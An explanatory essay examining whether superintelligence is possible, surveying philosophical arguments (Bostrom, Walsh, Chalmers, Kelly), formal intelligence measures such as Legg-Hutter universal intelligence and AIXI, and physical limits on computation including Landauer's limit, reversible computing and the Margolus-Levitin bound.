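# Is superintelligence physically and computationally possible?

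## What would have to be true for superintelligence to be impossible?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far above that of the most capable humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the usual definition, describing it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that such a machine would design better machines, which would design still better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. Many later writers call this event the singularity.

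People who doubt that superintelligence is possible often point to limits that are mostly well established. Nothing travels faster than light, every computer needs energy, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can settle certain questions, and weather forecasts become unreliable after a couple of weeks. Some conclude that intelligence must have a ceiling too, and that machines will therefore never far surpass humans. Whether that follows depends on how high the ceiling is and what kind of limit creates it.

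In Bostrom's definition, "greatly exceeds" excludes a machine that is only slightly better than the best people. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, so a machine that can do no better than draw with a careful child at noughts and crosses could still qualify.

### Three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general domains. Adding members or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things with language that other animals cannot.

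The three forms suit different tasks, but Bostrom argues that each could eventually lead to the others. For example, a very fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. Anyone who holds that superintelligence is impossible therefore has to rule out all three.

The arithmetic is simplest for speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site of a book that warns against building such systems, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire about a hundred times a second. Transistors are thus about ten million times faster. If doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine would still be 10,000 times faster and would get through a year of human thought in under an hour. The estimate covers only passing on a signal, not the computation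 that determines whether a neuron fires, though the site's writers doubt that this would need many more sequential steps.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that speed alone does not bring intelligence, because a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also does not count a gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. Speed multiplies whatever ability is already there, as in the dog example. But a machine with the abilities of a good mathematician, running at 10,000 times human speed, would fit a forty-year career into about a day and a half. Whether one calls that a superintelligence or a very productive human-level mind, it would greatly outperform people at any work that takes them a long time to think through.

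Collective superintelligence works best on tasks that can be split into parts, and its members lose time communicating. One commenter under the reading-group guide used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The count is informal, and the discussion contains no data to check it against. Neither time lost to communication nor a shortage of easy discoveries implies a ceiling, but the estimated decline is a reason to doubt that a thousand times as many minds would produce a thousand times the results.

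### Three claims that the debate runs together

People who say that intelligence has limits may mean one of three things. They may mean that there is a ceiling on how well any possible mind could perform. They may mean that this ceiling is near human level, so that even the best possible machine would be only a little better than the best people. Or they may mean that progress will stop before anyone builds a superintelligence, wherever the ceiling is. Only a ceiling near human level would make superintelligence impossible. If progress stopped for some other reason, superintelligence would still be possible, even though no one would ever build it.

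Knowing that a limit exists reveals little about how high it is, as the history of travel shows. No vehicle can outrun light, which travels at about 1.08 billion kilometres an hour, but this limit did not stop aircraft from outrunning horses. A galloping horse reaches about 70 kilometres an hour and an airliner cruises at about 900, roughly one order of magnitude faster. Light is about seven orders of magnitude faster than the horse.

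The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that reason is presumably finite, because temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows. He then asks what evidence we have "that the limit is not us". Cosmologists do not know whether space is finite, but even if every physical quantity is, it follows only that intelligence has a limit somewhere. Kelly offers no evidence about where that limit is. Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to those limits. He adds that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper bound just recently. Chalmers has no measurement to back this judgment of plausibility, but he does give a reason for it.

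Kelly has a more interesting objection to the words "virtually all domains". He says that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities and that no engineer can optimise all of them at once. He expects machines to exceed us in many of these abilities, but no single machine to exceed us in all of them, just as no machine today beats an average person at every physical task. Leaving aside how to measure such different abilities, engineers do face these trade-offs when choosing between designs with the same resources. A generalist machine will probably do worse than a specialist of equal size. But it need not do worse than a human if it has a thousand times the resources, since a human brain also has to divide fixed resources among many abilities.

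One can argue that progress will stop without claiming that machine intelligence has a limit. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), a public conversation with Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said that a bridge across the Atlantic is possible but that nobody will build one in the next thousand years, because it would be foolish and cost too much. He thought that many AI projects, including conscious machines, were likewise possible in principle but not worth making. Chalmers replied that armies, financial firms and scientists would have strong incentives to let fast machines act on their own. They disagreed about money and motives, but both assumed that such machines are possible in principle.

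Chalmers's 2010 paper gives a longer list of ways in which progress might stop short. Smarter systems may be possible, but creatures like us may be unable to build them, or each improvement may lead to a smaller one. Wars, disasters and resource shortages might also intervene. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, because people or the machines themselves might choose not to build the next generation or might prevent others from doing so.

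### Hard limits, contingent limits and the unit of computation

A hard limit follows from physical law or mathematical proof, and no design can exceed it. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd derives such limits from the speed of light, the gravitational constant and the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects. He warns that engineers may never reach them, however ingenious they become.

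A contingent limit holds for a given technology, budget or design and changes with them. Skull size, for example, limits human brains but not data centres. Single-processor speed is another contingent limit. It levelled off in the early 2000s, and chip designers turned to running many processors side by side, where they met new limits on how well work divides. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), a survey of the subject, reports that many known limits either are loose, meaning that they lie far from anything engineers can build, or can be worked around, though engineers then run into secondary limits. It describes some limits as so loose that they can be ignored.

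Comparing a limit with a brain or a machine requires a common unit. In AI this is usually the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measure a rate. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the pace of a modern AI chip, does nearly 10²⁰ in a day. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three hardly matters when the gap in question is a factor of ten million.

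FLOP measure the computation that goes into thinking, and a system could use far more computation without thinking much better. Kelly quotes a message from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about AI, saying that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and in algorithms. If Kurzweil is right, seven orders of magnitude more computation might add only a few levels. Headroom here means the distance between human performance and the best possible performance, whether in computation or in ability. Physicists can calculate the headroom in computation. It is harder to establish how much headroom in ability comes with it, and a distant physical limit on computation is only indirect evidence about that.

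### The argument an impossibility claim must complete

Whoever argues from a limit to the impossibility of superintelligence has four things to show:

1. The limit is real.
2. It applies to thinking machines, and not just to brains or to one type of chip.
3. It binds close to human level.
4. Nobody can work around it, whether with a different design, more hardware or answers that are approximate but good enough.

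All four conditions must hold for the same limit. The speed of light is a real limit that applies to aircraft and has no workaround, but it doesn't prevent them from flying faster than a horse can run, because it is far above a horse's speed. An argument from the size of the skull fails an earlier condition, since skull size doesn't limit machines. The sceptic needs a limit that is both nearby and impossible to work around, but hard limits may be very far away, and people can often move the nearby ones, such as this year's budgets and chips.

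The third condition requires a low ceiling in so many domains that no machine could greatly exceed people in virtually all of them, which is what Bostrom's definition of superintelligence demands. The ceiling is certainly low in some domains. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Roman Yampolskiy, 2017), a reply to Walsh, gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved completely, so a program can play it perfectly and no greater intelligence could do better. A few such games do not rule out superintelligence. Finding problems that no machine can solve is not enough either. If people cannot solve them either, these problems give people no advantage, and Yampolskiy points out that a system need not solve them to count as superintelligent.

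An incomplete argument that superintelligence is impossible does not show that it is possible. Establishing that it is possible requires separate evidence about how far intelligence can exceed the human level and whether a machine could reach those levels.

### Toby Walsh's argument from the limits of intelligence

One of the six arguments against the singularity in Walsh's paper is about limits, and it begins with those set by physics. Nobody can accelerate past the speed of light, know both the position and the momentum of a particle with complete accuracy, or say for certain when a radioactive atom will decay. Walsh argues that any thinking machine will be subject to the same laws, but he concedes that the limits on an electronic or quantum machine are likely to be much higher than the biological and chemical limits on a brain.

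Walsh also suggests that intelligence, like other complex phenomena, may have emergent limits, which machines could run into whether they improve quickly or slowly. His example of an emergent limit is Dunbar's number, which comes from an observed correlation between the brain size of primates and the size of their social groups, and which puts the limit for humans at between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He concedes that there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to such a limit, but he also sees little reason why the limit must lie far beyond us.

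The physical limits in this argument are real and apply to machines, but Walsh himself places them higher for machines than for brains. An emergent limit might be lower, but he does not identify one for intelligence, and the limit in his example can move. If group size rises with brain size, a larger brain raises that limit, and a machine's designers can add hardware. The argument therefore does not establish the third condition, and Walsh does not claim that it does. He uses it only to answer people who assume there is unlimited room for intelligence above the human level, and it is a fair reply to them.

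The two possibilities are probably not as evenly balanced as "equally" suggests, though. Elsewhere in the paper, Walsh argues that Copernicus and Darwin taught us we are less special than we would like to believe, so human intelligence is probably not a tipping point at which runaway growth begins. The same reasoning counts against a ceiling at human level, which would also make us special. Yampolskiy replies that limits definitely exist but may be so far away that nobody reaches them in practice. He also suggests that the constants of physics might change over time, but this reply is much weaker because physicists have not established any such change.

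Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016 and said that many of his colleagues did too. He was arguing against runaway growth, in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence then increases exponentially, quickly passing ours by orders of magnitude. Without runaway growth, he thought, people might have to painfully program much of a superhuman machine themselves. "Superhuman" is a lower bar than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", so this forecast does not commit Walsh to superintelligence in that sense. But he did expect machines to surpass us, so he did not mean his paper as evidence of a ceiling at human level.

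## Does intelligence have a maximum in theory?

Skill at games such as noughts and crosses and checkers has a maximum, since nobody can improve on perfect play. In noughts and crosses, anyone can find a perfect strategy by working backwards from the finished games, each of which is a win, a loss or a draw. One move earlier, the player whose turn it is will choose the move with the best result for them, so that position has the same result. Repeating this step back to the empty board gives the best move in every position. Computer scientists call this minimax search, and in principle it works for any two-player game of finite length without chance or hidden information.

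Checkers took far more work to solve. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta finished a computation begun in 1989 and proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to perfect. He lost only a handful of tournament games in some forty years, and in 1992 he beat the group's program, Chinook, by four wins to two with 33 draws. A player who makes no losing mistake can draw even against a perfect program, so checkers leaves very little room to improve on the best human play.

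Chess and Go also have perfect strategies, but the number of possible games is far too large for anyone to search them all. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter suggests that the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Without a perfect player to compare against, nobody can measure exactly how far people fall short, but matches against machines give a minimum. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version by 100 games to nil. Perfect Go play is therefore well above the best human play. The strongest chess programs also outplay every grandmaster, and they mostly draw with one another. The draws may mean that these programs are close to perfect play, though programs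 that share the same weaknesses would also draw.

### A score for general intelligence

Intelligence in general has to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines it informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turns this definition into a formula.

In their framework, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and after each one the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

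The score of an agent π, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

E is the set of environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe, including random behaviour with computable probabilities, and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler environments count more.

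Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. The weights also give specialized systems low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, can only play chess, so it scores below a simple program that just records which actions have led to rewards.

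*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. The dispute matters because changing the weights can change which agent ranks highest.

### A toy case

Suppose only three environments exist. In each, the agent presses a left or a right button in each of two rounds. In "left rewarded", every left press earns a reward of 0.5, and in "right rewarded", every right press does. In "switching rewarded", the agent earns a reward of 1 if its second press differs from its first. Let the shortest programs for these environments be one, two and three bits long (real ones would be longer), which gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

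| Agent | Left pays (1/2) | Right pays (1/4) | Switching pays (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Starts right, repeats if paid, otherwise switches | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Starts left, repeats if paid, otherwise switches | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The maximum is 0.75. To score 0.875, the agent would need full reward in all three environments, so it would have to know before its first press which environment it was in. More speed or memory would not help, because the agent lacks that information. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues more generally that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

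Legg and Hutter give an example of how the best available choice can still turn out badly. A stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note only if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but doesn't know that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

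### AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale

Hutter had already defined the agent that achieves the highest possible score, and named it AIXI. At each step, AIXI weights every environment in E by how simple it is and how well it accounts for everything that has happened so far. It then considers all possible future actions and responses, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In the toy case, it would start with left, then repeat or switch. AIXI maximises the same weighted sum that defines the score, so no agent can score higher.

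Intelligence on this measure therefore has a maximum, but much of that result comes from the definition. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so every agent's score is bounded, however the agent works.

No computer can run AIXI, because doing so requires calculating K(μ). That means finding the shortest program that produces a given description, and some shorter candidates may run forever without producing anything. No algorithm can identify all of these, because the halting problem is undecidable. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were known, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible in practice.

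A program can still find some uncomputable quantities by revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can find AIXI's choices even in this way. However, a program can find choices this way if we accept slightly less than the best expected reward.

Computable agents can also get as close to the top score as one likes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less and less. A machine could then store AIXI's choices for the first thousand or million steps in a table, act arbitrarily afterwards, and score almost as high as AIXI. Such a table exists mathematically, although no general method can fill it in for every length. It follows that no computable agent is the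 best on this scale, since another can always score slightly higher.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the formula, the reference machine determines that language. It is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, the choice of machine matters little in the long run, because a bad one adds only a limited number of errors.

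An agent that acts has no such protection. In the toy case, suppose a different reference machine describes "right pays" in one bit and "left pays" in two. The agent that starts with right then scores 0.75, and the former winner drops to 0.625, even though neither agent has changed.

In an extreme example from Leike and Hutter, an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever, or to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. Agents that reach heaven then score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001. The designer of the measure can put any particular version of AIXI near the bottom by choosing which action leads to heaven.

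They can also make AIXI behave foolishly by giving it what they call a dogmatic prior (a prior is the set of weights with which an agent starts). They pick any computable behaviour and give a large weight to an environment that is normal as long as the agent sticks to that behaviour, but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. As long as AIXI expects even a small reward from sticking to the behaviour, it never deviates, so it never discovers that deviating would not have ended its rewards. If the behaviour is to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while someone tossing a coin would be right half the time. On some reference machines, doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

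The formula can't show how close people are to the maximum unless researchers first agree on a reference machine. If, as Hutter assumes, a computer could in principle reproduce human behaviour, then a given person would score almost the maximum on one reference machine and close to zero on another, built using the heaven-and-hell construction.

One reply is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They may well be right, but their proposal requires a criterion for what counts as simple or natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive one from how short a program each machine needs to simulate another, but found that the average he needed does not exist.

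*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour, and suggests adding exploration as another way to reduce the problem. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually learns to perform well on average whatever the reference machine, but it has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

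### Would a ceiling prevent an intelligence explosion?

Hutter defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to far beyond human level, and an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time. Under these definitions, any upper bound on intelligence would prevent a singularity, but it would prevent an explosion only if it were too low to allow intelligence far beyond human level, though Hutter notes that an upper bound seems at first sight to make an explosion impossible.

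The choice of scale also affects what growth looks like. Suppose that a perfect chess player has intelligence 1 and that the best program at time t has intelligence t. Progress is then steady and stops at the optimum. If we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − t) instead, their intelligence goes to infinity as t approaches 1, even though they play the same games. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible for chess, but he is less sure about the real world, where a tiny advantage near the top might decide which agent survives or gains power, much as split seconds decide a race. He admits that the analogy is weak, but it at least shows that a limit on scores need not limit the consequences of a small lead.

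A machine's intelligence could also stop growing well below any theoretical maximum. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence, and so treat whatever emerges as perfectly rational or all-knowing. Different explosions might level off at different points.

Hutter separates intelligence from speed. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If its operators double the speed of both the minds and their world, each thought still takes the same number of ticks of the simulated clock, so the inhabitants notice nothing. If they have a window onto the outside world, the people there seem to slow down but not to become less intelligent.

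Speeding up only the mind or only its surroundings does make a difference. A mind that runs faster than its surroundings can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions until it has extracted all it can from limited information. If the surroundings run faster, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. A fast machine working among people is in the first situation, so the fact that a uniform speed-up can't be detected from inside is no argument against a speed superintelligence.

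If intelligence has an upper bound, minds that reach it can differ only in speed and in the information available to them. If people were close to the bound, they could record what the faster minds did, play it back in slow motion and understand it. Hutter thinks it unlikely that people are that close.

His reasons are about plausibility. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and these differences are not only in speed. He knows of no good argument that humans are near the top even of what biology could produce. But he also points out that behaviour once considered irrational often makes sense once someone identifies the goal behind it, so humans may already achieve their goals almost optimally. He doubts this "but cannot rule it out either". *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes him as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent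 than a human, as opposed to faster, but sure that there is plenty of room for improvement overall.

Legg and Hutter also left open how high humans would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing signals from human sense organs. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether humans would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, and only experiments could tell. A low human score would mean more room above the human level.

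### The best possible use of a fixed budget

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two maxima in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*. A fixed amount of computation allows only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best by any given standard. With unlimited computation, there is still an optimal way to pursue any given goal. Christiano thinks nothing in the physical universe could reach that optimum, because doing so would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the agent might be in.

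Christiano guesses that the time needed might grow double-exponentially, that is, as a power whose exponent is itself growing exponentially. For example, 2^(2^n) is about four billion when n is 5 and has 309 digits when n is 10. He offers this as speculation, but the argument about fixed budgets is sound. The limit it gives is contingent, since a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does and more. The argument gives no reason to think that the human brain makes the best use of its limited budget, or that machines must have the same budget.

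### The best possible policy for a physical body

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, looks for a maximum level of intelligence that does not depend on a reference machine. He thinks AIXI's problems come from treating software as a mind separate from the hardware that runs it, much as Descartes separated mind from body. Software is only a configuration of hardware, so a program's performance is not well defined on its own.

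Bennett therefore starts from the physical system. Its "vocabulary" is the set of true-or-false statements about the world that its construction allows it to express. A task consists of inputs and correct outputs, and a policy is a rule that narrows down the possible outputs. Bennett argues that the best policy that fits the known examples is the weakest, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open. Suppose pressing a red button on a Tuesday has opened a door. "Press the red button" and "press the red button on Tuesdays" both fit, but the first excludes less and is more likely to work again. Bennett's upper bound combines the vocabulary that gives the most scope for weak policies with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary.

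Bennett concludes that this bound is unattainable in practice, because anything we build has a finite vocabulary and a very large one could make tasks intractable. He also expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, to be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. He is comparing it with idealised agents such as AIXI. People also have finite bodies and vocabularies, and Bennett does not calculate how far people or machines are from his bound.

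Bennett's result also depends on the assumption that every task is equally likely. He defends it on the ground that any other choice would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But real environments present some tasks far more often than others, so an agent that is best on average over all possible tasks may not be best at the ones it encounters. Bennett has replaced the choice of reference machine with a choice of task probabilities, which also affects the result.

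### The best possible rate of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC reasoning test, comes closest to placing the maximum near human level. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. A program with unlimited training data can be very skilled at a task while showing little intelligence by this definition.

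*Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by the blogger Alex Towell, quotes a later post in which Chollet concludes that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where improvements eventually become marginal. Towell takes him to mean that human intelligence is already close to the optimum. On this view, the advantages machines have in speed, memory and recall are separate from intelligence, and people can mostly get them by using tools.

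Learning efficiency plausibly has an optimum, since no learner can extract more information from the data than they contain. Towell identifies this optimum with Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI relies on. Solomonoff induction also needs a reference machine. A bad choice of machine causes extra errors that hardly matter over a million predictions but can matter a great deal when a learner has seen only three examples, which is where human efficiency is supposed to be impressive.

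The evidence that people are near the optimum is weak. Towell cites human scores of about 85 per cent on ARC, with AI systems well behind. But in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on the original version of the test, using a very large amount of computation, and later models have scored higher. These models had learned from far more data than any person sees, so their scores do not show that they learn more efficiently than people. The earlier human lead showed only that people were ahead of the machines of the time, not how close they were to the optimum.

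Towell objects that an efficient learner on one kind of problem may be a poor one on another. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, that no algorithm is best across all possible problems. The theorem alone does not show that people are weak at any problem that matters. His more specific argument is that people can hold only about seven items in working memory at once, and writing 500 variables in a notebook does not let anyone consider all of them together. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which depend on how thousands of parts interact. Scientists had worked on that problem for decades with computers and all the other tools available to them.

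AlphaFold learned from a large collection of known protein structures, so Chollet could reply that it shows skill more than efficient learning. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so skill is what matters for whether it is possible. A machine could learn no more from each patient than a doctor does and still, after learning from millions of patients, be far better at recognising a disease that most doctors see once in a career.

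## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

More computation can only add to what a machine can do, so the physical limits on computation matter. Physicists have derived separate limits on the heat a computer must give off, its speed and its memory. Each limit holds only under certain conditions, which people often leave out when they quote it.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

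E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 K, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. A data centre that drew one gigawatt and worked at this limit could erase 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

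Erasing a bit sets it to a fixed value, say 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. But the basic laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so some trace of the old value has to survive. If that trace doesn't go into another bit of the computer, it goes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat.

As Lloyd recounts, the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must dissipate this much energy. He was wrong, because the minimum applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it loses information when it outputs 0, which could have come from any of three input pairs.

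Cooling a computer lowers the limit, but the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the saving. At −269 °C (about 4 K), the minimum is some 72 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator, however, uses about 71 joules to pump each joule of heat back up to room temperature, which brings the total back to kT ln 2 at room temperature. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C and flips using an estimated five times the physical minimum. Its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips shrinks considerably once the refrigerator's energy is included. Cooling would save energy in deep space, where the surroundings are already at about 3 K.

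### Computing without erasing

A computer that never loses information avoids Landauer's minimum. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can run entirely in reversible steps, which the machine could retrace to its starting point. One building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if both of them are 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two, so the gate computes AND without losing its inputs.

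Because such gates keep their inputs, leftover bits pile up, and erasing them would generate the heat that the gates avoid. A reversible computer can compute the answer, copy it into blank memory and then run the computation backwards, which returns every leftover bit to its original value. This takes about twice as many steps and needs memory to hold the leftover bits until they are reset. *RENESIS* (2026) describes a design tool that turns ordinary circuits into reversible ones. For each circuit, the tool compares the extra wires, unwanted outputs and un-computing with the energy recovered to check whether the conversion is worthwhile.

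Even a reversible computer gives off some heat, because it has to correct errors and erase old results to reuse memory. Lloyd puts the heat from discarding each erroneous bit at kT ln 2.

Ordinary chips lose far more energy in switching voltages than Landauer's limit requires. A gate that abruptly charges a capacitance C to a voltage V loses ½CV² as heat. Adiabatic switching raises the voltage gradually over a time t and loses (RC/t)CV², where R is the resistance of the switch. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) gives the ratio of the gradual loss to the abrupt one as 2RC/t, provided that t is much longer than RC. A rise that takes 20RC therefore loses a tenth as much energy as abrupt switching. Ten times as many gates, each running ten times more slowly, could in principle do the same work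 with a tenth of the energy.

Real circuits save less than the formula suggests. In simulations, Łukowski and colleagues found that one adiabatic design used as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary logic at reduced frequencies. Some energy was lost however slowly the voltage changed, because the transistors stop conducting before all the charge has returned to the supply. At low frequencies, more charge also leaked away during each cycle. An inverter, the simplest gate, needed six transistors instead of the usual two. At its best balance of energy and delay, it used roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cycle, tens of thousands of times Landauer's limit.

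### What the test chips have shown

The London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Ice River combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that swings the voltage up and down like a pendulum. Vaire's engineers put most of their effort into the power supply and, eeNews Europe reported, limited the logic on their first chip to simple shift registers and adders. In May 2025 the company had said its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but Kahn (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

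Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) at the University of Edinburgh reported a larger saving in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*. Their chip, which sorts tiny black-and-white pictures of arrows by direction, used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than they simulated for an equivalent conventional design. This figure covers only the supply that drives the artificial neurons' main calculations. The chip runs at 1 MHz, about a thousand times slower than an ordinary processor. It recovers energy but is not fully reversible, so it does not escape Landauer's limit.

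Larger savings exist only in calculations so far. The design in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) would recycle about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones, and reports that Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) still described Vaire as having one promising component, with further demonstrators to follow. Reversible computing can avoid Landauer's limit, which is a hard limit on erasing information, but engineers have hardly begun to use it.

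### Energy and speed

A computer's speed has a limit of its own. To complete a step, a computer normally has to reach a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the previous one. Physicists call two such quantum states orthogonal. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that getting from one to the other takes a time of at least

t = h/4E

If each step is one change of state, a computer can perform at most 4E/h steps a second, where E is its average energy above the lowest energy it can have and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. This is about 6 × 10³³ steps a second for each joule of E.

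The proof is short, and an appendix to *Spacetime foam* (2008) reproduces it. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, the lowest being zero, with weights p₀, p₁, p₂ that add up to 1. Let S(t) measure the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t. It begins at 1 and is 0 once the two are orthogonal. Its real part is the sum of pₙ cos(2πEₙt/h), and its imaginary part is minus the sum of pₙ sin(2πEₙt/h). For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term gives

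Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, so are its real and imaginary parts. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/(4E).

A system that cycles through many orthogonal states needs longer for each step than one that alternates between two. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* gives the minimum time per step for a cycle of N states as (N − 1)h/(2NE), which approaches h/(2E) as N grows. Long computations of this kind therefore run at about half the maximum rate.

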